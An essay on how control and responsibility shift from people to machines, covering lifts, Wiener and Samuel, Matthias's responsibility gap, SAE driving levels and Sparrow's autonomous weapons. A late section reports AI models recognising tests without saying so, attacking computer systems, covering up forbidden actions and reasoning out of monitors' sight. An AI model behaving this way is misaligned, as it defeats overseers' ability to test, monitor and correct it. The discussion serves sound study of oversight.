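# How control and responsibility pass from people to machines, from mechanical devices to learning and embodied systems

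## Control, responsibility and four generations of machines

Automation is the transfer of a task, or part of one, from a person to a machine, along with some control over it. A century ago, an attendant rode in the lift, closed the doors and worked the lever that moved the car. Today the passenger presses a button, and a controller that engineers designed years earlier closes the doors and moves the car. If the doors injure someone, it is less clear than it used to be who should be held responsible. Philosophers, engineers, psychologists, accident investigators and lawyers have studied this problem, which has become harder now that some machines learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by people.

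Nearly every case involves an operator and a maker. The operator is the person who puts a machine to work or supervises it while it runs; for software, this is usually the user. The maker is the person or company that designs, programs, trains or manufactures the machine.

### Control

Control over a machine is the ability to foresee what it will do and to change its behavior in time to affect the outcome. A passenger on a runaway train lacks control because they have no way of stopping it, even if they know exactly what it will do next. A worker beside an emergency stop button can stop the machine, but lacks control if they don't know it is about to go wrong.

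The words "in time" matter as well. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so the steering commands work but take effect too late, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible for the loss. Much shorter delays can have the same effect. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 55 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to look up and grasp the wheel.

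Philosophers often use "control" more narrowly, to exclude knowledge. On the standard view in analytic philosophy, as the Blog of the APA (2023) describes it, a responsible person must meet both a control condition and a knowledge condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose how to act. Matthias includes knowledge of the facts in control itself. This broader sense suits machines because an operator who cannot tell what the machine will do next usually cannot tell when to step in either.

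### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose a lift's doors close on a passenger's arm and break it. The door sensor had failed, a technician had skipped the last inspection, and the passenger had reached in to hold the doors for a friend.

Causal responsibility is the part a person or machine played in bringing about the outcome, regardless of blame. The sensor, the technician and the passenger all have some of it. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. The technician who skipped the inspection to get home early is a good candidate. The sensor is not a candidate, and the passenger probably isn't either, since people hold lift doors every day. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify the events to those entitled to ask. The building's manager may owe the injured passenger and the safety inspector an account even after doing nothing wrong. Liability is the legal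 duty to pay or be punished for harm. It can exist without moral fault, so a court might make the building's owner pay even though the owner hired a reputable maintenance firm and had no reason to doubt it.

People don't always separate these concepts in everyday speech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they overlap even in the scholarly literature. However, a different person can be responsible in each sense. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) add role responsibility, the duties that come with an operator's job, and describe how it can diverge from causal responsibility. An operator may have the duty to prevent an accident but lack the authority to take the necessary action, or have the authority but find the system too opaque to control. Because of chance, an operator who is free to override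 every decision of the machine may also have little effect on how things usually turn out. In any of these cases, Douer and Meyer write, the law may treat the operator as fully responsible.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible when many people contributed to a harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Therac-25 as its classic computing example. In the 1980s this computer-controlled radiation machine gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the two researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person. Such a case differs from a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.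 AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* stresses this difference, arguing that trouble in finding the responsible person is common and old, and does not show that no such person exists.

### Four generations of machines

Machines differ in who fixes their behaviour and when. The steam engine governor, which James Watt began fitting to engines in the late 1780s, is a mechanical device with two heavy balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. The maker fixes this behaviour before the engine runs by choosing the weights, arms and linkage, and an operator can watch the whole mechanism at work. But makers did not foresee everything governors would do. Some "hunted", meaning the engine's speed kept swinging up and down instead of settling,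 and engineers took decades to work out the mathematics of why.

A programmer who writes a program line by line fixes its behaviour, which stays the same until somebody edits the code. Matthias gives the example of expert systems, which apply written rules to a narrow subject such as diagnosing faults in a motor. The rules are explicit, so people can inspect and correct them at any time. This makes it possible to foresee what the program will do, but not necessarily easy, because a long program can contain errors that no one has noticed, as the Therac-25's did.

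A trained neural network contains no such list of rules. It is a learning system, a machine whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience and not only from rules someone wrote. One of Matthias's examples is a network that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. During training, a procedure compares the network's answers with the correct ones and gradually adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections until the answers match. The trainer doesn't have to be able to explain what distinguishes a cancer cell. The maker still determines much of the network's behaviour, but indirectly and during training, by choosing the examples and deciding which errors to avoid. Here the developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange.

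Some learning systems keep learning after delivery. Matthias describes a ninety-floor tower in which software runs sixteen lifts and adapts to the traffic. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software learns to leave idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to learn a different pattern. The maker chose the learning method, but passengers supply the experience that determines where the lifts wait. Most of the AI models behind today's chatbots are more like the cancer detector, since their makers do most of the training before release. Users then steer the model with instructions, and an AI agent (software built on such a model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages) can do a lot in response to one short instruction.

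A self-driving car is an embodied system because it joins software to sensors and moving parts. Its maker designs the hardware, writes the code and trains the networks beforehand, but the situations the car must handle arise on the street. People may also help remotely during the trip. *J3016* (2021), a standard from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, describes a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

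New generations have not replaced old ones, and an embodied system usually contains the other three. A self-driving car, for example, has mechanical brakes and steering, code written by programmers, and trained networks that recognise pedestrians. After a crash, investigators may find a worn part, a programming error, a gap in the training data, or a combination of these that no single team at the manufacturer was aware of.

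### Control passes function by function

People rarely hand a whole task to a machine at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives engineers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It groups these functions into four types: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each type separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work and does not simply reduce it.

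The division makes it easier to see losses of control that a job description does not show. Judges in several US states have used software that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again. The judge still decides and passes sentence, but the software does the analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judges did not fully understand how it arrived at the probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Douer and Meyer describe a starker case, in which a person learns everything they know about an event through a system and has no independent source to check it against. If the person then does what the system indicates and the action causes harm, the person formally made the decision, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it.

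When a machine performs most or all of the functions, the person usually keeps only supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching the machine and stepping in only when needed. Douer and Meyer distinguish this from shared control, where human and machine jointly produce each action. Supervisory control appeals to designers because it seems to keep a person in charge with few drawbacks. Whether it does so depends on whether the supervisor can spot a failure and correct it in time, so advocates of "meaningful human control" ask for more than a person's presence.

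### The driving levels

The best-known scale of this kind is SAE International's, which sorts driving automation into six levels by how the system and the person divide the driving.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most warnings or a brief emergency intervention | Drives | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises | Driver |
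| 2 | Steering and speed together | Watches, responds to events and supervises | Driver |
| 3 | All of the driving, under defined conditions | Stays ready to take over after an alert or an evident fault | System |
| 4 | All of the driving, under defined conditions, including reaching a safe state when something fails | Rides as a passenger | System |
| 5 | The same, wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive | Rides as a passenger | System |

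At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road. In SAE International's words, the driver "need not supervise" the system, but must respond when it requests help and notice obvious trouble such as a broken suspension part. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, likewise explains that a Level 3 driver need not monitor the road but must always be available to resume driving. The driver may therefore stop paying attention to traffic and, a little later, have to deal with the very traffic that the system could not handle. At Level 4, the person no longer has to be ready to take over. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places Waymo's driverless cars at this level.

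The user's power to take back control of the car also changes with the level of automation. Under the 2021 standard, a system at Levels 1 to 3 disengages immediately when the user asks, but a system at Level 4 or 5 may delay. A delay can be sensible, since a passenger who has been asleep is not fit to take the wheel at speed, but it means the person in the car has given up part of the ability to intervene along with the duty to watch.

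A level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, even if the person does not perform it. The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* gives the example of someone who neglects the road while using Level 1 cruise control but still has the role of driver. The manufacturer sets a feature's level and defines its proper use, so observers cannot work out the level just by watching the car. The 2021 text calls the levels "technical rather than legal", so a car's level does not by itself determine who pays after a crash.

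The levels also do not follow the generations of machines. Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. They needed no driver because engineers had made the surroundings simple enough to predict, whereas a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. How much control passes to a machine is therefore a separate question from how well anyone can foresee its behaviour.

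### The traditional rule

For most machines, it has been enough to follow a rule of thumb that the operator is responsible for the consequences when the machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible when it does not. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule assigns responsibility according to control, since a specification (on Matthias's account, the operating manual) lets the operator predict what the machine will do. The rule has always needed adjustment in some cases. Douer and Meyer note that manufacturers could also be responsible for failing to install proper safeguards, and a machine without a guard may still be working as its maker specified.

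AI Futures recounts that when lifts no longer had attendants, the blame that would once have fallen on them moved to the manufacturer for faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance or the passenger for misuse. Apparently nobody complained of a gap in responsibility. This precedent is a good reason not to assume that automation by itself leaves no one responsible. But those lifts followed fixed instructions, so an inspector could check whether one had worked as specified. It is less clear what standard an inspector should use for a lift that has spent a week learning from passenger traffic to a conference on floor 34.

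Philosophical arguments and formal models help us judge whether the rule can still work for such machines. Experiments on operators, data from deployed systems and accident investigations are evidence of how much control people really keep. Studies of blame and the legal record are evidence of who is held responsible in practice, and that may not be the person who had control.

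## The argument that makers lose control as machines learn

People were already arguing about whether makers lose control of learning machines when very few such machines existed. In May 1960 the journal *Science* published an article by Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The number of computers used in American manufacturing was growing quickly, from seven in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong (2004) in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*.

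### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took this to mean that a machine always stays under human command, so somebody can step in at any time and change what it does. Wiener thought this attitude came from older machines, which supplied only power, and that it did not suit machines that learn.

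The main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). Such a program gives every legal move a score, for instance

score = w₁ × (pieces gained or lost) + w₂ × (freedom to move) + w₃ × (command of the board)

and plays the move with the highest one. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each factor counts. In a simple program they never change, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it in every game. A learning program stops from time to time, goes back over the record of past games and calculates which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. It then plays on with the new weights.

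Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play better than the program's author in 8 or 10 hours of play. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of factors that might matter, but did not specify how much each factor mattered or whether it helped or hurt. Wiener, who put the time at 10 to 20 hours, concluded that learning machines escape the "completely effective control" of the person who made them.

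Samuel gave up little control by losing to his checkers program, since he could still switch the computer off. Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but his more serious concern was that they may do so only long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is no use. Being able to stop the machine doesn't solve this. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the limbs send back no information about their position. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt after learning six months too late that the bottles weren't selling, even though the owner could have stopped the factory on any day in those six months.

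Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

Samuel was right that the program's aim came from people. Wiener's own later definition of learning, in *God and Golem, Inc*, supports this. He wrote that a system learns if it adjusts its method to do better by some criterion of merit. Somebody has to choose that criterion. In checkers it was winning, and practice would not have changed it.

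That doesn't mean Samuel could foresee the moves. When someone asks a computer to multiply two fifty-digit numbers, the answer follows entirely from what they typed, but they don't know what its middle digits will be. Wiener was right that a maker can be the source of everything a machine does and still be unable to predict it or correct it in time. In the terms of the previous section, Samuel was defending the maker's causal responsibility and Wiener was denying the maker's control, so both can be correct.

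Wiener still held the maker responsible. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with later had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This makes the maker's duty heavier and means it must be met before the machine starts. Samuel (1981), in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Wiener had told an interviewer, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", which is also a human failing, so the two men seem to have been closer on responsibility than their quarrel suggests.

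Samuel's reply is weaker for machines that learn from people other than their programmers. When a lift in an office tower learns from its passengers' journeys, the passengers also supply some of what goes into it, and they are not following any rule or intention of the programmer's.

### Matthias's argument in steps

Wiener concluded that makers should take more care before they start a machine. In 2004, Matthias concluded that it is unjust to hold the makers of some machines responsible for what those machines do.

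The argument begins with the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do in normal use and in response to what. Before the sale, only the maker knows this. Once the operator knows it too, the operator can use the machine to carry out their own decisions. Matthias describes this as a transfer of control from maker to operator. By switching on a machine that works as the manual describes, the operator also accepts responsibility for the results. Set out in steps, the rest runs as follows:

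1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action.
2. For ordinary machines, the traditional rule satisfies this condition, because the manual gives the operator control and the maker answers when the machine departs from it.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts. Nobody can write a full manual for it in advance, and neither maker nor operator can predict its particular actions.
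4. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine has information that people lack, works too fast for them or handles too many variables at once.
5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones that people can verify cannot do the same jobs.
6. Therefore there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Premises 4 and 5 rule out two obvious solutions, having someone watch the machine and no longer using it. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which matters for the first premise. It is plausible that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, but much less plausible that nobody should have to pay, since liability can exist without moral fault. A company can also owe the public an explanation of an accident it did not foresee. So even if every premise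 about machines is true, the argument applies to moral responsibility but mostly not to liability or accountability.

### What the programmer loses at each step

To support the third premise, Matthias follows the programmer's job through a series of techniques, each of which takes something away.

A programmer who writes code line by line chooses every instruction the computer carries out. Anyone competent can read the program, follow the programmer's explanation and check it. Matthias concludes that every error in such a program is the programmer's.

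With logic programs, such as the expert systems of the previous section, the programmer still writes the rules, but separate software searches through them for conclusions, so the programmer loses control over the order in which the steps run. Matthias doesn't think this is a big problem, because the rules remain readable.

A neural network replaces the programmer's readable rules with a large table of connection strengths that nobody can interpret directly. The trainer can test how the network responds to particular cases, but cannot look up what it has stored or what it has failed to store. Matthias thinks the second limit is even more important. If the training images never included some rare kind of cancer cell, the network has no blank entry to show that it is missing.

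In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, measures the results and adjusts itself. When it does this while in use, the programmer no longer has a finished product to test, because the system keeps changing after any test. The programmer also has to permit mistakes, because the system improves by trying actions that may turn out badly. Matthias points out that this is odd by the usual standards of engineering, where an error means that someone did something wrong.

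Genetic programming imitates evolution. The computer generates many candidate programs, throws out the worst, recombines the best and repeats until one works. The designer of a neural network still chooses its layout and decides what its inputs and outputs mean, but Matthias argues that the designer in genetic programming gives up even that and builds a machine that programs itself. This claim seems a little too strong, since the designer still picks the test that determines which candidates survive.

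The last loss of control comes with autonomous agents, which are programs or robots that act by themselves at a distance. Matthias's examples include space vehicles, the targeting systems of missiles and the programs that index the internet. The programmer can no longer watch the product, and may not hear about a fault until it is too late to step in.

Control has several parts, and a maker can lose one while keeping the others, so these cases don't form the steady progression that Matthias presents. A program that indexes web pages may consist entirely of ordinary code, so its maker can read every rule but can't watch it work. If a neural network stays in a laboratory, its maker can watch everything it does, but can't read the network as one reads code.

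The argument's starting point also overstates how well people understand ordinary code. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis, Rosenberg (1980) analysed why people could not understand large, complex computer systems, well before neural networks were in common use. The Therac-25's programmers did not foresee its overdoses. Still, an error in a written program is in the text, where a competent reader might have found it, so it makes sense to ask who should have looked. A neural network has no such text, and examining its weights more closely would not have helped anyone in 2004.

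### The rover and the lift

Matthias's first worked case is a version of the Mars vehicle from the previous section that steers itself and learns. Whenever it crosses a piece of ground, it stores a video image of the ground with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It uses these estimates to decide whether to go around similar-looking ground, but one day it drives into a hole.

The operator gave no command that sent the vehicle there. The programmer can reply that the code was correct and the method sensible, because similar ground usually looks similar on video. The vehicle's decision also depended on images it collected after landing, which the programmer had never seen. Matthias concludes that neither is responsible.

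Whether this is right depends on details that the example leaves out. Suppose that on Mars a dust-filled hole can look just like firm ground. If geologists had told the programmer this, the programmer could have foreseen this kind of accident without knowing where or when it would happen, and could have programmed the vehicle to test doubtful ground before putting its weight on it. If nobody on Earth had any reason to suspect such holes, the programmer has a much better excuse. But the programmer of a vehicle with fixed rules would have the same excuse, because it rests on ignorance about Mars and has little to do with the vehicle's learning.

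In the second case, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer says the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be able to prove mathematically that the system will eventually minimize total waiting time.

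That proof concerns total waiting time, which can fall even when one person waits much longer. Suppose the software gives a quiet floor less priority, so that 100 passengers on a busy floor each wait 20 seconds less while one person on the quiet floor waits 30 minutes more. The passengers on the busy floor save 2,000 seconds and the other person loses 1,800, so the total falls by 200 seconds, which is an improvement by the software's measure. The long wait may therefore result from the goal that the manufacturer chose. In Wiener's terms, that goal would be an imitation of the purpose that the building's owner had in mind.

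The manufacturer could also have prevented the wait without predicting it. An engineer can add a fixed rule that overrides the learned part of the software and gives any call older than five minutes the next free lift. The manufacturer can then say that nobody will wait half an hour while the lifts are working, even though it still can't predict where they will be at ten o'clock on Tuesday.

A similar reply works for another of Matthias's cases, in which a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Its maker may never have thought of galloping, but anyone who sells a toy that can change how it moves around a home can foresee that it might hit somebody, and can limit its speed. Matthias shows that the maker cannot predict the particular act. The maker can still control the kind of harm, as long as they can describe it in advance and build a limit against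 it. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines with so many possible actions that nobody can list the harms.

Matthias also writes that the programmer passes part of the control over the machine to its environment. The environment does gain influence, but the passengers who teach the lift where to wait don't know they are doing so and couldn't say what it will do next. If control means being able to foresee and change what the machine does, the passengers have not gained any. It is more accurate to say that the maker has lost some control and nobody else has gained it.

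### Accidents that are nobody's fault

In Matthias's original Mars example, nobody is responsible when the technician loses the vehicle in a sandstorm. Matthias finds this unremarkable. Society accepts that some accidents are no one's fault and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. It isn't obvious, then, why harm from a learning machine should create a responsibility gap rather than count as another such accident.

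Matthias argues that the usual verdicts on who is responsible for these machines, including "nobody", do not fit our sense of justice because no one has enough control over what the machines do. But lack of control is also why "nobody" was the right verdict in the sandstorm. The argument is incomplete without a further reason why people should accept that verdict for the storm but reject it for the lift.

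The number of cases could be one such reason. Matthias stresses that it is growing. A society that can cope with an occasional blameless accident may struggle when such accidents become common because learning machines drive its cars and diagnose its patients. This is a practical worry about how to share costs, and taxes and insurance might still address it.

A better reason to distinguish the lift from a sandstorm is that people chose to run the risk and benefited from it. A company designed the lift, chose its goal and made money from selling it, and a building owner bought it to save people time. When the executive misses the meeting, it therefore seems wrong to treat the loss like bad weather. I think this is mostly why Matthias's examples are persuasive. But this reason suggests that the people who made those choices are responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that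 nobody is.

### Known error rates

A maker who cannot predict a machine's individual acts may still know how often it goes wrong. Matthias argues in a footnote that this knowledge does not help settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still occur.

But hardly any machine is guaranteed to work correctly every time. If a company knows that its cancer test misses one cancer in every 10,000 patients, and it sells a million tests, it should expect about 100 missed cancers. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the number will very probably fall between 80 and 120. The company can't tell which patients' cancers will be missed, but it can predict the total quite precisely and can reduce it by improving the test or selling fewer.

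People already hold each other responsible on this basis. A driver who runs red lights every morning can't say which pedestrian they will eventually hit, but nobody accepts this as an excuse. Matthias could reply that the driver is taking an unreasonable risk, whereas the maker of the cancer test is not. In his example, the test is for remote areas without an experienced pathologist, and its developers did what they could to avoid missed cancers. This is a good defence because selling the test was a reasonable choice. It would work equally well if the company had foreseen every error, so it doesn't depend on a loss of control.

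Error rates are unreliable in some cases, and Matthias's position is stronger there. A rate holds only for conditions like those in which it was measured. A lift that has learned new behaviour since its last inspection no longer has a known error rate, and neither does a cancer test used in a region where the disease looks different under the microscope. Errors may also not be independent. If a million copies of a program share one flaw, a change in the world can trigger it in all of them at once, and the range of 80 to 120 no longer applies.

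### Selling a machine that learns

Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts at all, if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the point that matters to many victims. Even if the manufacturer had no control over the half-hour wait, it fully controlled whether to sell the lift and what to tell the buyer.

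But a warning that the lift may sometimes neglect a floor does less than an ordinary manual, which lets the buyer control the machine. It only lets the buyer decide whether to take the risk, and the executive on floor 34 never saw the warning.

Matthias adds that there may have been no safer system to sell, which brings in the fifth premise. This argument is much more convincing for some of his examples than for others. It is strong for the cancer test, where the alternative may be no diagnosis. A learning lift mostly shortens waits, and older lifts also reached every floor. A robot dog that can teach itself to gallop is not a necessity. Where people could easily do without the machine, it is harder for its maker to claim that society left them no choice. Later philosophers have based several replies on what makers and users chose beforehand.

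### How the premises fit the AI systems of 2026

Matthias worried mainly about machines that keep learning after delivery, but the makers of many current AI models fix the weights before release. A company can therefore test the same version that its customers use, which restores the separation between training and use that Matthias expected to disappear. Makers who run a model on their own computers can also watch how people use it, and withdraw it. A lift maker cannot do this with a lift it has sold, and neither can a company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

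However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because it also depends on the model's input, including the user's instructions, documents, results from tools and notes from earlier sessions. An AI agent that managed the lifts in Matthias's tower and read a log of last week's calls each morning could start sending lifts to the conference on floor 34 without any change to its weights. The passengers would be shaping its behaviour through the log, much as they did through the learning algorithm.

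*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that passing a test case shows only that a neural network can handle that case, because a small change in the prompt might still produce a dangerous result. This is true if testing is meant to guarantee safety, but it understates the evidence that tests can provide. A large random sample of real requests gives evidence about how the model will handle similar requests. It gives much less evidence about how the model will handle new tools, unusual documents or users trying to make it misbehave.

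Makers also keep learning about models they have already finished. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an earlier paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed that creators and users routinely discover capabilities, including harmful ones, even years after training a large model. The weights stay the same during that time, so this is another case of the late understanding Wiener described.

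Matthias's claim that nobody can read a neural network holds up less well today. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of turning a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One language model converts the activity, a long list of numbers, into a description. A second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

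The researchers used the technique before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In some cases, the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. This finding helps the maker understand the model, but it also weakens the argument that relies on known error rates, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

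Cammarata is more hopeful still, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Earlier researchers had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks were hopelessly tangled. Cammarata attributes the apparent tangle to fixable design problems. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image network made sense, but 99 to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers this as a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods carry over to their unpublished designs. Even if they do, knowing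 what each neuron responds to is some way from predicting what billions of them will do together.

The laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

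Part of the reason for the change is that an easier method, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of trouble, but Lindsey warns that more of this reasoning now happens without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. Makers can already see more of that activity than Matthias thought possible.

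Lindsey also describes investigations into unwanted behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators try to find out what happened inside the model and what in its surroundings led it to act as it did. Their findings can show who contributed to the harm and help the maker prevent further cases, but they come too late to give the maker control over the act being investigated.

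A company that has found a dangerous behaviour in a model with fixed weights knows that its customers are still using the same weights. If it leaves the model in service unchanged and the behaviour causes harm again, it can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

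## Whether a responsibility gap exists and how it might be closed

A machine can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even if its maker took every reasonable care and had no warning of a fault. The best-known argument that nobody is responsible in such a case concerns weapons and comes from *Killer Robots* (2007) by Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

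Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft acts for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. This aircraft has no pilot, so Sparrow considers who else might be responsible.

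It would be fair to blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

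Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders long-range shelling accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that the comparison may be close enough if an autonomous weapon is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its decisions without determining them, and he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for those decisions. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

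Sparrow uses child soldiers as an example of fighters who fall between these categories. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle don't fully control them. But the children are too young to understand the moral side of what they do, so they don't deserve punishment either. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to stay in this middle region for the foreseeable future.

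The argument also depends on the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow writes that killing when nobody can be held responsible treats enemies "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to a weapon whose nature makes such cases typical. Using such a weapon is unfair to the victims if nobody takes the blame, but blaming the officer would also be unfair.

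Matthias left it unclear why harm from a learning machine should trouble people more than harm from a sandstorm. Sparrow's case suggests an answer, which is that someone is normally to blame when surrendering soldiers are bombed, whereas people don't expect anyone to be to blame for a storm. Himmelreich (2019) uses this idea to define a gap as a case where a machine with only minimal agency does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. Peter Königs objects that the human might have had an excuse, depending on details the definition leaves open. This is a difficulty for Matthias's lift example, since an attendant who neglected a floor for half an hour might have had a good reason, but it is much harder to think of an excuse for the bombing.

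The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the one that excuses the commanding officer. Unpredictability may excuse the programmers, but Sparrow says that it may not excuse the officer. The officer is excused only if the machine makes a decision in some fuller sense, which Sparrow leaves "somewhat mysterious". Suppose a missile's image recognition mistakes a tractor for a tank, and the missile kills the farmer. Nobody could have predicted this particular error, but we have little more reason to say that the missile decided to kill him than we would if a stray shell had hit him. For weapons like this, the comparison with artillery holds and the officer remains responsible.

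Sparrow also accepted that armies could avoid the problem for some time by having a person approve each attack. He expected them to give this up eventually, because combat would become too fast for human decisions and enemies would attack the radio links. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) describes similar pressure on the American military today, which fears that hesitating will put it at a disadvantage against China. But Filler thinks the most urgent danger is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgment. If so, the commanders would still be responsible for those judgments.

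### Denials of the gap

Himmelreich objects that Sparrow's kind of argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. An officer who could have kept the weapon on the ground had some control over whether it killed anyone. Himmelreich argues more generally that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

However, this control is crude. The officer could have prevented the massacre only by cancelling the whole mission, much as a train passenger could have avoided a derailment by staying at home. Unlike the passenger, the officer has the job of choosing suitable weapons, so it is reasonable to ask whether the officer chose well. But this doesn't show that the officer controlled what the weapon did afterwards.

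Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies the gap on more general grounds. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as follows. If responsibility can be traced to a human, there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, the demand for someone to blame has no basis, so there is still no gap.

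The second half of this argument is not an objection to Sparrow, who already agrees that there may be no fitting target for blame. He worries that armies will build weapons that produce more such cases. Even if a bereaved family is wrong to look for a culprit, the army may still have been wrong to buy the weapon.

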